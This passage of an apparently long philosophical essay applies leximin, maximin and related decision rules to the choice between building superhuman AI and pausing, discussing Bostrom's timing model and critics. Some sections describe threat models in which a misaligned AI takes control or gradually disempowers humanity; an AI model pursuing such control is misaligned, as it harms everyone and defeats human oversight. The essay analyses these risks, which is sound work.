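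Set-based leximin is still sensitive to how we divide outcomes. If quick extinction is worth 0.01, as before, building has the set {0, 0.01, 2} and pausing has {0, 1}. The second-worst distinct outcome is now 0.01 for building and 1 for pausing. The rule therefore switches from building to pausing because one of the extinctions that building could cause has become slightly less bad. Leximin still selects building when given the same values for the four states.

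Axioms can still conflict when options are described as sets of outcomes. As Barberà and colleagues recount, Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg studied two conditions on rankings of sets. One is the Gärdenfors principle, which set-based leximin satisfies. The other is that adding the same outcome to two sets never reverses their order. Kannai and Peleg proved that no complete and transitive ranking can meet both conditions if there are at least six outcomes, no two of them equally good.

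### Comparing which states lead to extinction

The protective criterion compares the sets of extinction states by inclusion and doesn't count them. If we split a state, its copies fall into the same sets as the original, so the result stays the same. Barberà and colleagues mention such comparisons as a way to use information about states without giving any weight to their number.

The protective criterion ranks one option above another exactly when leximin does so under every way of splitting the states. Suppose the criterion gives no verdict on options a and b, and consider the worst level of outcome that they reach in different sets of states. Each option must reach this level in some state where the other does not. If we split such a state for a into enough copies, a will reach the level in more states than b, and leximin will rank b higher. If we do the same for b, leximin will rank a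 higher. But if the protective criterion does rank one option above the other, leximin agrees however we split the states.

If the hazard kills everyone despite an aligned AI, the protective criterion selects pausing, so leximin does too, however the states are split. In the original example, the protective criterion ranks neither option above the other, so leximin favors building only because of how the states are listed, and no answer is independent of that list.

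Giving each state a probability could provide an answer. Kinds A and B would then share the probability that alignment is hard, so the total probability of extinction would stay the same however many kinds there were. But this abandons the assumption of complete ignorance that led to leximin.

Gajdos and Kandil (2007), in *The ignorant observer*, try to use probabilities while still assuming ignorance. They discuss Harsanyi's thought experiment, in which an observer doesn't know which member of society they will be. Harsanyi treats this ignorance as knowledge that every position is equally likely, which Gajdos and Kandil find "highly dubious". They instead represent complete ignorance as the set of all possible probability distributions.

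If we apply this idea to states, we could prefer an option when it makes extinction less likely under some distributions and no more likely under any. This is the same as the protective criterion's first test. A distribution could put all the probability on any one state, so an option passes only if its extinction states are a proper subset of the other's. Neither building nor pausing passes, because building makes extinction more likely if we are almost certain that alignment is hard and no hazard will come, and pausing makes it more likely if we are almost certain that alignment is easy and a hazard will come.

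Gajdos and Kandil's own axioms do lead to a complete ranking. It scores a social arrangement as

θ × (the lowest value) + (1 − θ) × (the average value),

where θ is between 0 and 1. Applied to states, the first term is 0 for both building and pausing. If θ is 1, the options tie, and if it is less than 1, the average decides. But the average depends on how many states there are, so the problem comes back.

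### Whether the principle of insufficient reason does better

The principle of insufficient reason also depends on the list of states, since it gives each one the same probability. Suppose extinction is worth 0, stagnation 1 and flourishing f, and we split "alignment is hard" into h kinds without splitting anything else. Building leads to flourishing in two states, so its total is 2f. Pausing leads to stagnation in every state without a hazard, so its total is h + 1.

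Under the principle of insufficient reason, if f is 2, building still wins by 4 to 3 when there are two kinds of alignment failure. The options tie with three kinds, and pausing wins with four. If f is 1,000, pausing doesn't win until there are 2,000 kinds. Leximin switches to pausing as soon as there are two, no matter how good flourishing is. The principle of insufficient reason is less sensitive to splitting because it takes into account the size of the benefits, which leximin ignores.

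The table shows how six rules respond to splitting if flourishing is worth twice as much as stagnation:

| Rule | Original four states | Two kinds of alignment failure | Two kinds of hazard | Four kinds of alignment failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Leximin | Building | Pausing | Building | Pausing |
| Set-based leximin | Building | Building | Building | Building |
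| MINthenMAX | Building | Building | Building | Building |
| Protective criterion | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Insufficient reason | Building | Building | Building | Pausing |

But splitting states can change the ranking in fewer choices under leximin than under the principle of insufficient reason. That principle ranks one option above another under every splitting only if the first dominates the second. Otherwise the second is better in some state, and enough copies of that state will give it the higher total. Leximin's verdict also stays the same under every splitting when neither option dominates, as long as the protective criterion gives a verdict. For example, Denœux's investor would buy stock 1 under leximin however they split the scenarios, whereas a single split changed their choice under the principle of insufficient reason.

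Neither rule is worse in general, but leximin is worse for the choice between building and pausing. Each option leads to extinction in a state where the other does not, so leximin's ranking depends on how many extinction states are listed for each option.

Defenders of the principle of insufficient reason can also respond more easily than defenders of leximin. They already use probabilities, so they can say that equal probabilities were only a starting point, and that splitting a state should divide its probability instead of adding to it. A defender of leximin could likewise give each state a weight and divide it when the state is split. But they would then have to say how much weight "alignment is hard" should have compared with "the hazard comes", and they adopted leximin because they thought nobody could determine such weights.

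## What the second-worst outcomes of building and pausing might be

When building and pausing lead to extinction in equally many states, leximin compares their outcomes in the remaining states. In the four-state example, those outcomes were only flourishing and stagnation. But humanity could survive either choice and still face a terrible outcome, and leximin compares the terrible outcomes before the good ones.

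An outcome includes the whole future, so a plague that kills a billion people before humanity recovers and flourishes is very different from the same plague followed by permanent tyranny. For each disaster below, it matters whether people could later undo it.

### Surviving the construction of superhuman AI

A misaligned AI might take control of the world without killing everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about what people concerned with the long-term future should prioritize, gives the example of an AI that disempowers humanity but conserves the species, as people have conserved giant pandas. The paper classes this as an existential catastrophe because the resulting future would have almost no value. Bostrom also thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody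 has observed such a system, so both sides have to argue from what its goals would probably be. If it did keep some people alive, they would be very unlikely to regain control from a system much more intelligent than they are.

People could also lose control gradually. Companies and governments that let AI systems make their decisions might outcompete those that don't, until nobody has a practical way to take the decisions back. *Beyond Existential Risk* allows for a voluntary handover of control to AI, and its list of existential catastrophes includes evolutionary processes that irrevocably erode everything of value. It also raises the good objection that people in the future will probably understand such processes and could coordinate to stop them. This objection is most convincing early on, while people still run the institutions that would coordinate. Gradual disempowerment is therefore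 reversible at first but may later become permanent.

A third possibility is that alignment succeeds, but only for a few people. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and an obedient AI could replace them. The resulting dictatorship could be permanent, especially if the dictator never aged. In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's timing paper, a commenter called cousin_it argues that we are more likely by the day to narrowly miss a good outcome because the powerful align AI to themselves and dominate everyone else forever, which for many people might be worse than death. cousin_it's evidence is how powerful people have behaved in the past. Another commenter replies that, in a major difference from the past, there is no economic reason to enslave people when machines do everything better, but leaves open whether the rich and powerful would want to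 harm the poor or would be mostly selfish and help them if it cost almost nothing. A third commenter answers that some people enjoy dominance for its own sake.

Finally, AI could cause a severe disaster from which humanity recovers. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of human-level generality might spread the ability to make new bioweapons, make vast swarms of autonomous drones possible, or raise the stakes between rival countries until they go to war. He doesn't estimate how likely these are. Pausing just after such systems appear would prolong the danger. Recovery is plausible if enough people and knowledge survive, but the civilization that emerged might have worse prospects.

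### What could go wrong during a pause

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but gives little evidence for any. One commenter dismisses most of the list as straw men. Five possibilities matter most here.

The first is a surveillance regime that outlives its purpose. To enforce a halt, governments would need to know who has large numbers of chips and what they do with them. Bostrom fears that a strong control apparatus could push the future in a totalitarian direction, particularly under a worldwide prohibition. Yet he also describes a much lighter arrangement that would not require watching ordinary people, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centers are idle. The danger grows with time, because dangerous models might one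 day run on consumer hardware, and enforcement would then have to extend to every home or fail. It is unclear whether people could overthrow such a regime, though one commenter on Bostrom's paper suspects that totalitarian systems without superintelligence would collapse before very long.

During a pause, secret or military projects might overtake open ones. A moratorium with an exemption for national security would move the work into the military, where Bostrom expects less transparency, more emphasis on destructive uses and a higher risk of an AI-assisted coup. Members of an international agreement would be tempted to cheat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) acknowledges that the lack of ways to verify AI agreements could make a mutual moratorium less feasible. It also reports an example that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited against a ban. Shortly after prominent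 scientists called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. The paper itself argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium, since a country that wins the race may lose control of what it builds. If a secret project did succeed, the results would be the same as those of building, and just as hard to reverse.

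A pause could also end in a rush. If hardware and algorithms keep improving while nobody trains large models, whoever restarts can move much faster than before. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem. At the start of an agreed pause, a rival needs 12 months to catch up, but after 24 months of compliance it needs fewer than six, because computing power has accumulated. Pausing is still much safer than racing in the model's baseline, where the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent if the rivals race and 6.7 per cent if both comply for 24 months, though these figures depend on hazard levels that the model takes as given. A treaty could also restrict chips and research into algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, so that less progress would accumulate during the pause. A rushed restart can be reversed as long as nobody has lost control of the AI it produces.

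In the four-state example, a successful pause leads to lasting stagnation. Bostrom explains how a moratorium meant to be brief could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should, just as people who put off a cold swim "until tomorrow" may do the same every day. This could happen even if no individual is inconsistent, because successive leaders may each be too young and healthy to feel any urgency. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this if there were several independent developers, so it is mainly a danger under a single dominant power or a worldwide authority. Stagnation is the easiest of these outcomes to reverse, because people who have survived and kept their freedom can change their minds.

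The last is continued exposure to pandemics and war. Advanced AI might have prevented some of them, so a longer pause means more years at risk. But humanity may be able to recover from those that don't kill everyone. Existing AI may also cause some of these dangers, and a pause would at least stop it from becoming more powerful.

How likely each of these outcomes is depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, since this requires no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that pauses alone has at most 12 months before its follower overtakes it. A government moratorium could last longer but brings in the military and the bureaucracy. An international prohibition could last longest and is the most likely to become permanent.

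| Outcome short of extinction | Mainly a risk of | Could people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes control, with survivors | Building | Almost certainly not |
| Gradual disempowerment | Building | Early on, but perhaps not later |
| Dictatorship entrenched by AI | Building | Probably not |
| Severe disaster, followed by recovery | Both | Yes, by definition |
| Permanent surveillance regime | Pausing | Perhaps, if it has no superintelligence |
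| Secret or military project takes over | Pausing | Probably not |
| Rushed restart | Pausing | Until someone loses control |
| Lasting stagnation | Pausing | Yes, while people remain free to choose |
| Non-fatal pandemics and wars | Both, but for longer if humanity pauses | Usually |

### Bostrom's case for a short wait

In his timing paper, Bostrom weighs the dangers of building superintelligence against those of waiting. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery. He rejects the comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play is safe. The heart disease stands for both the risk of a global catastrophe and ordinary mortality. By his figure, 170,000 people die every day, which comes to 62 million a year.

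The paper considers only people alive now, and only how long and how well they live. In the simplest version, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching gives an expected (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on x would be one third.

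Maximin and leximin both reject a launch in this simple version, however small x is, because 40 years of life in every state is better than immediate death in one. The worst cases of launching and never launching would tie only if never launching could also lead to immediate death for everyone, and leximin might then choose differently.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful one, 1/1,400. If the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it at the rate r, a launch after t years fails with probability p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). The expected number of years a person has left is

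(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁.

The first part counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it succeeds and the years that success would bring. Setting the derivative to zero shows that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

or immediately if it is already lower. The initial risk therefore affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept in the end. The second column of the table gives this acceptable risk, and the others give Bostrom's waiting times.

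| Yearly fall in risk | Acceptable risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | 19% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
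| 99% | 0.5% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes acceptable. They are also short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Long waits require a high initial risk and slow but useful progress.

Bostrom tests how far this depends on his assumptions. If people care less about years in the distant future, they should usually wait longer. For example, if the risk starts at 50 per cent and never falls, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year changes the best choice from launching now to never launching. If life after a launch is much better than life now, people should generally wait less, though beyond a certain point further improvements make little difference. People who dislike gambling with their lives should wait somewhat longer, but if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year,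 even they would accept a final risk of about 20 per cent. If effective anti-ageing treatments were available, it would be best to wait longer, since fewer people would die in the meantime. Giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time left.

Bostrom's practical conclusion comes from a more detailed model, in which safety research speeds up once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy. In one scenario, such a system arrives in five years. The risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months afterwards, and by 25 per cent over the following year. If the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best plan is to wait 3.6 months after the system arrives. If people could also speed up its arrival, the best plan is to do so and then pause for 1.3 years.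 Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that developers should test systems during the pause and let the results determine when it ends, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Replies to Bostrom

Much of the criticism concerns what the model includes. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objects that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agrees, and replies that he was working out one component of a more complex moral view and doesn't endorse that component as the whole truth.

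Even a modest concern for later generations changes the results considerably. Another commenter adapted the model to people who would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the wait increases from eight months to almost eleven years, and the risk at launch drops from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent.

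Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom suggests reading the probability of doom as the expected fraction of humanity that a launch would kill. A commenter points out that, on this reading, the simple model would favour a launch that killed 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years rather than the 40 expected without a launch. Hardly anyone would accept this exchange, so the calculation must leave out something important about how gains and losses are distributed.

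Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, and doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom partly answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that studying the consequences of a choice can inform whoever ought to make it. This is fair, but it means that the 97 per cent figure does not establish what anyone may impose on others.

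Other commenters think the model leaves out alternatives. Medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and preserving people's brains might allow a later generation to revive them. Bostrom accepts that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but thinks that longevity research has been slow and that few people would choose to have their bodies preserved.

For leximin, the most serious omission is the one cousin_it identified. In Bostrom's model, a launch leads either to death or to a long and healthy life, never to disempowerment or tyranny. Once the extinction states were equal in number, leximin would compare outcomes like disempowerment and tyranny first.

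### The case for a long halt

Yudkowsky and Soares call for a global ban on building superintelligence. Bostrom describes this as a treaty with no end date, though they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered people of exceptional intelligence. They think building it now would almost certainly kill everyone, and if they are right, Bostrom's own model supports a long halt. With a 3 per cent discount rate, an initial risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year justifies waiting about 93 years. If the risk never falls, nobody should ever launch.

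A long halt can be justified without so much pessimism, however, if what matters is humanity's survival. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) distinguishes state risk, the danger of remaining in a vulnerable situation, from transition risk, the danger of leaving it. According to Bostrom's summary of the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. Suppose, for illustration, that dangers other than AI have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after 29 years, when that risk will be below 1 per cent. In Bostrom's model, the same initial risk and rate of progress justified a wait of eight months.

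The two answers differ because Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, at a rate of one person in 40 each year, while Binder's approach counts only the loss of humanity's future. Binder's approach seems to give the strongest argument for a long halt. Someone who accepts it can be fairly optimistic about alignment and still want to wait for decades, if safety research continues and the background danger stays low.

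Many people support at least a conditional halt. The October 2025 statement, signed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among others, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

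The best argument against a long halt is that its benefits depend on when it happens. If most safety progress requires access to the systems that researchers are trying to make safe, decades without them may reduce the risk very little. A long halt also needs strict enforcement, which brings back the dangers of secret projects and permanent surveillance. Bostrom and Binder assume in their models that someone can simply choose the date.

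### Disempowerment against tyranny

Suppose that each option leads to extinction in two of four states, and that the remaining outcomes include one serious danger on each side. Building might end in permanent disempowerment by AI, and pausing in a tyranny that grew out of the regime enforcing the halt. From worst to best, the outcomes are:

| | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
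| Building | Extinction | Extinction | Disempowerment | Flourishing |
| Pausing | Extinction | Extinction | Entrenched tyranny | Stagnation |

Leximin selects building if tyranny is worse than disempowerment, and pausing if disempowerment is worse. The 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom wants to prevent, and everything else that makes flourishing better than stagnation, affect the choice only if tyranny and disempowerment are equally bad, in which case leximin selects building. If either were worse than extinction, the verdict would be the same, but maximin would reach it without a tie-breaker.

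Reasonable arguments support both rankings, though some people may be unable to rank these futures at all. Tyranny may be worse because human rulers sometimes want their subjects to submit or suffer, while an AI with no interest in people might leave them to live comfortably, like animals in a reserve. But *Beyond Existential Risk* describes the reserve as a future of almost no value, whereas a future under a permanent dictator could have any value from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wanted. A tyranny that emerged from a pause would also lack superintelligence, at least at first, so it might one day fall. If it did, the outcome would not be permanent tyranny, and pausing would look better.

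Either option could lead to disempowerment or tyranny, so the ranking of these two outcomes is not the only thing that matters. For example, building could lead to a dictatorship entrenched by AI, and pausing could lead to disempowerment after a rushed restart. Suppose there are five states, each option leads to extinction in two of them, and stagnation is better than both disempowerment and tyranny.

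| Other outcomes of building | Other outcomes of pausing | Leximin if disempowerment is worse | Leximin if tyranny is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disempowerment, tyranny, flourishing | Tyranny, stagnation, stagnation | Pausing | Pausing |
| Disempowerment, tyranny, flourishing | Disempowerment, tyranny, stagnation | Building | Building |

In the first row, building leads to two of these bad futures and pausing to only one, so pausing wins however we rank the futures. In the second row, both options lead to the same bad futures, so the choice depends on flourishing. Defending building therefore requires showing either that pausing leads to as many of these bad futures or that the ones it leads to are worse.

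Leximin is much less sensitive to tyranny if a regime of control would prevent extinction in some state of the world. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century, but make the future 5 per cent less valuable by increasing authoritarian control and reducing cultural and moral diversity. The paper judges this a bad trade-off. Suppose we add a state in which everyone dies whatever governments do, and give the best future a value of 100. The outcomes are then (0, 95, 95) with the world government and (0, 0, 100) without it. Leximin selects the world government, and would still select it if it made the future 95 per cent less valuable.

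## When worst cases are nearly tied, vague or incomparable

Leximin compares second-worst outcomes only if the worst ones are exactly equal. In the four-state table, the worst outcomes are equal because every extinction has the value 0. But extinctions differ in date and cause, and either difference can break the tie.

Suppose a misaligned AI would kill everyone this decade, while the hazard that comes during a pause would kill everyone in fifty years. If the extra decades of life are worth something, the later extinction is less bad, and maximin selects pausing without a tie-breaker.

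Extinctions on the same day could still differ depending on their cause, such as in how painful they are or what happens to other animals. These differences would be very unlikely to balance exactly. The clearest exact tie is a single event that kills everyone whatever humanity chooses, such as the vacuum phase transition in Bostrom's example.

Applied strictly, then, leximin would rarely compare anything beyond the worst outcomes. It would choose between building and pausing based on which extinction is slightly worse, and few people consider that the main question.

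### A tolerance for near-ties

The obvious fix is to add a tolerance. Suppose we count two outcomes as tied if their values differ by less than 1, and we compare three policies that pause for different lengths of time. A longer pause makes the bad outcome slightly less bad and the good outcome slightly less good.

| | If things go badly | If things go well |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 5 |
| Short pause | 0.6 | 4 |
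| Long pause | 1.2 | 3 |

No pause beats the short pause, because their bad outcomes are only 0.6 apart, which counts as a tie, and 5 is better than 4. The short pause beats the long one in the same way, since 0.6 and 1.2 also count as tied and 4 is better than 3. But the long pause beats no pause, because 0 and 1.2 are too far apart to tie. Every policy loses to another, so there is no best option under the rule.

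If the chooser compares the policies two at a time and keeps the winner, the result depends on which pair they compare first. They end up with the long pause if they start by comparing no pause with the short pause, but with no pause if they start by comparing the two pauses. A smaller tolerance doesn't rule out such cycles, because if we divide the tolerance and all the values by ten, the same cycle appears among smaller differences.

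Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, studied the preferences of people who cannot detect small differences. His best-known example involves 401 cups of coffee, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before, from one cube in the first to five in the last. Someone who likes one cube and dislikes five prefers the first cup to the last, but is indifferent between each cup and the next because they can't taste the difference.

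A ranking of this kind is called a semiorder. In a semiorder, strict preference is transitive even though indifference is not. If x is better than y by at least 1, and y is better than z by at least 1, then x is better than z by at least 2. Maximin with a tolerance therefore never produces a cycle. In the table, it would rank the long pause above no pause and leave the other two comparisons tied. The cycle arises only when leximin breaks those ties using another outcome.

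### Tversky's experiments on intransitive choice

The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder and built choices around it. His *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) gives the example of an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer picks the applicant with the higher score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. This rule sounds sensible, but it can lead the employer to prefer applicant A to B, B to C, and C to A.

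His first experiment used five gambles. The chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in equal steps, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw each chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who mostly chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times.

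Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, and Tversky's statistical test rejected transitivity for five. One participant chose each gamble over the next at least 75 per cent of the time, but the first over the last only 15 per cent of the time. When Tversky screened another 36 students, 13 showed this pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

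In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky retested the 15 who seemed to ignore small differences in ability, with applicants spaced to suit each student's apparent threshold. About 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants produced cycles, compared with the 20 per cent he would have expected from students whose preferences were transitive but whose choices were inconsistent. None of the students realized that their preferences were intransitive, and some flatly denied it.

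Later researchers have disputed how much of this intransitivity is real. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) argues that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preference is lacking. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the eight gamblers' choices with more accurate methods and found that a transitive model fitted poorly for three of them. For six of the eight, its Bayesian analysis gave the most support to a model that allows cycles. But a threshold best described only one of those six, and the other five seemed to weigh the difference in odds against the difference in prizes. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

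So the experiments are weak evidence that people follow tolerance rules, but better evidence that someone can choose in a cycle without noticing. The cycle in the table of pauses doesn't depend on the experiments, because it follows from arithmetic.

Tversky doubted that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. A tolerance saves effort and usually approximates what people really prefer, if nobody has arranged the options to exploit it. That defence works for hiring but is much weaker for policy on superhuman AI, where the people who propose the options and set the agenda often want a particular result.

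### Three reasons why a tie may be missing

The chooser may simply not know which extinction is worse. There might be a correct answer about death by AI and death by pandemic that further thought would reveal. One could then add the possible answers to the list of states. Suppose building always leads to the first kind of extinction and pausing to the second, and that the worse kind is worth 0 and the other 0.01. If we split each of the four states according to which kind is worse, the sorted lists are:

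- building: (0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 2, 2, 2, 2);
- pausing: (0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 1, 1, 1, 1).

The tie returns, and leximin selects building. But the tie holds only if extinction by AI, supposing it is the worse kind, is exactly as bad as extinction by pandemic would be if that were the worse kind. If extinction by AI might be even slightly worse than that, maximin selects pausing.

A different possibility is that "equally bad" is vague. Just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, there may be no exact point at which a later extinction by pandemic becomes less bad than an earlier one by AI. In the introduction to their collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz (2022) attribute a view of this kind to Broome, who thinks it can be indeterminate whether one thing is better than, worse than or as good as another.

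Finally, even when a ranking is clear, two options may be neither tied nor ranked one above the other. The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that some things are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues instead that such things can be comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Andersson and Herlitz mention the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist, which more information about their work would not settle.

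### Why incomparable outcomes are not ties

Raz's test for incomparability is known as the small-improvement argument. Suppose someone thinks that extinction by AI is neither better nor worse than extinction by pandemic. Now suppose the AI would kill everyone a day later, which is a slight improvement. If the two extinctions had been equally bad, the delayed one would be better than the pandemic. Most people who found the original comparison hard would find this one just as hard, so they can't have thought the two were equal.

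Leximin therefore goes wrong if it treats such outcomes as tied. Suppose there are two states, and each option leads to extinction in one of them. The third option is to build AI under restrictions that would delay extinction by a day but make even the good outcome slightly worse than stagnation.

| | Worst outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Extinction by AI | Flourishing |
| Pausing | Extinction by pandemic | Stagnation |
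| Restricted building | Extinction by AI, a day later | Slightly worse than stagnation |

Suppose extinction by AI ranks neither above nor below extinction by pandemic, and we treat this as a tie. Then building beats pausing because flourishing is better than stagnation, and pausing beats restricted building because stagnation is better than something slightly worse. But restricted building beats building because an extra day of life is better than none. This is the same kind of cycle as before, but it arises without a tolerance or any numbers.

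The small-improvement argument does not explain why two options fail to be tied. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that it does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness, and Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness. Her further argument for parity uses small steps. We could start with a pandemic so distant that it is clearly less bad than extinction by AI, then bring it forward one day at a time. If a one-day change can never make a comparable pair incomparable, the final pair must also be comparable. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that "comparable" is vague, so this reasoning resembles the argument that removing one grain at a time never destroys a heap.

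This dispute matters less for leximin than one might expect, because the cycle requires only that the chooser treat both comparisons with the pandemic as ties, for whatever reason. If the comparisons are vague, people could at least agree on a sharper meaning of "equally bad", but no such agreement would make incomparable outcomes equal.

### Sorting outcomes into bands

A chooser can avoid cycles by sorting outcomes into fixed bands of badness and applying leximin to the bands. Outcomes in the same band tie, and these ties are transitive because each outcome belongs to exactly one band. If two options still tie, the chooser can compare exact values, so that an option never ties with one that dominates it.

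The result now depends heavily on where the boundaries are. In the example of the three pauses, boundaries at 1, 2, 3 and so on put only the long pause's bad outcome above the lowest band, so the long pause wins. If we move them to 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, the bad outcomes of the short and long pauses share a band, and the short pause wins because its good outcome is better. If we then remove the boundary at 0.5, all three bad outcomes share the lowest band, and the option of not pausing wins.

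The choice between building and pausing is just as sensitive to how the worst band is defined. Suppose again that building risks extinction this decade and pausing risks it in fifty years. If the worst band is "extinction within a century", the extinctions tie and leximin selects building because building could lead to flourishing. If the band is "extinction within 25 years", leximin selects pausing.

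A boundary between bands is easier to defend if it falls in a wide gap between outcomes. Someone who values humanity's long-term future might think extinction in ten years and extinction in fifty are nearly alike compared with survival, and so put them in one band. Some cases would still be hard to place, such as a few survivors who last ten thousand years, but they can't affect the choice if no available option leads to one. This reasoning seems sound, but like a tolerance, it depends on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, which leximin must ignore to remain ordinal.

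### Accepting only verdicts that hold on every ranking

We could consider every precise ranking of outcomes compatible with what the chooser is sure of, instead of choosing one set of bands. We would apply leximin to each ranking and accept a verdict only if every ranking gives it. Philosophers call this approach to vagueness supervaluation. Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, mention a similar unanimity requirement, applied to different views of how plausible the states are, and note that it can leave options unranked.

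Unanimity cannot produce a cycle, because if a beats b on every ranking and b beats c on every ranking, then a beats c on every ranking. For the three pauses, suppose that each value could be wrong by up to 0.5 in either direction. The long pause still beats no pause, because its bad outcome is certainly better. The other two comparisons are undecided, because in each the bad outcomes could be in either order.

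In the four-state example, suppose that AI causes the two extinctions under building, a pandemic causes the two under pausing, and the chooser can't rank these causes. Leximin selects pausing if extinction by AI is worse and building if extinction by pandemic is worse, so there is no verdict. There is also no verdict for someone who is sure that extinction by AI is at least as bad but unsure whether it is worse, because leximin selects pausing if it is worse and building if the two are exactly equal.

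Unanimity does give a verdict in some cases. If the chooser is sure that forty more years of life outweigh any difference in cause, then a later extinction from pausing is less bad on every ranking, and pausing wins. Pausing can also win if the pandemic kills everyone even when humanity builds an aligned AI. But this depends on what happens if alignment is hard and the pandemic comes. Write A for extinction by AI, P for extinction by pandemic, S for stagnation and F for flourishing:

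| Who kills first if both threats arise | Building | Pausing |
|---|---|---|
| The pandemic | P, P, A, F | P, P, S, S |
| The AI | P, A, A, F | P, P, S, S |

In the first row, the options share two extinctions by pandemic. Building's other extinction is worse than stagnation, so leximin selects pausing on every ranking. In the second row, they share only one such extinction. If extinction by AI is less bad than extinction by pandemic, leximin selects building, even though building leads to extinction in three states and pausing in only two. Otherwise it selects pausing, so the choice depends on the ranking.

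### Leximin with a partial ranking

Computer scientists have defined a version of leximin that starts from the incomplete ranking itself. Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Preference Modeling with Possibilistic Networks and Symbolic Weights*, wanted to compare options, such as combinations of jacket, trousers and shirt, when they knew only some of the relations between the values involved. Such values can't be sorted from worst to best, so the rule works by cancelling:

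1. Cross out the outcomes that both options have in common, one for one.
2. Compare the worst of what remains. One option wins if each of its remaining outcomes is better than some remaining outcome of the other.
3. If neither option passes this test and some outcomes remain, there is no verdict.

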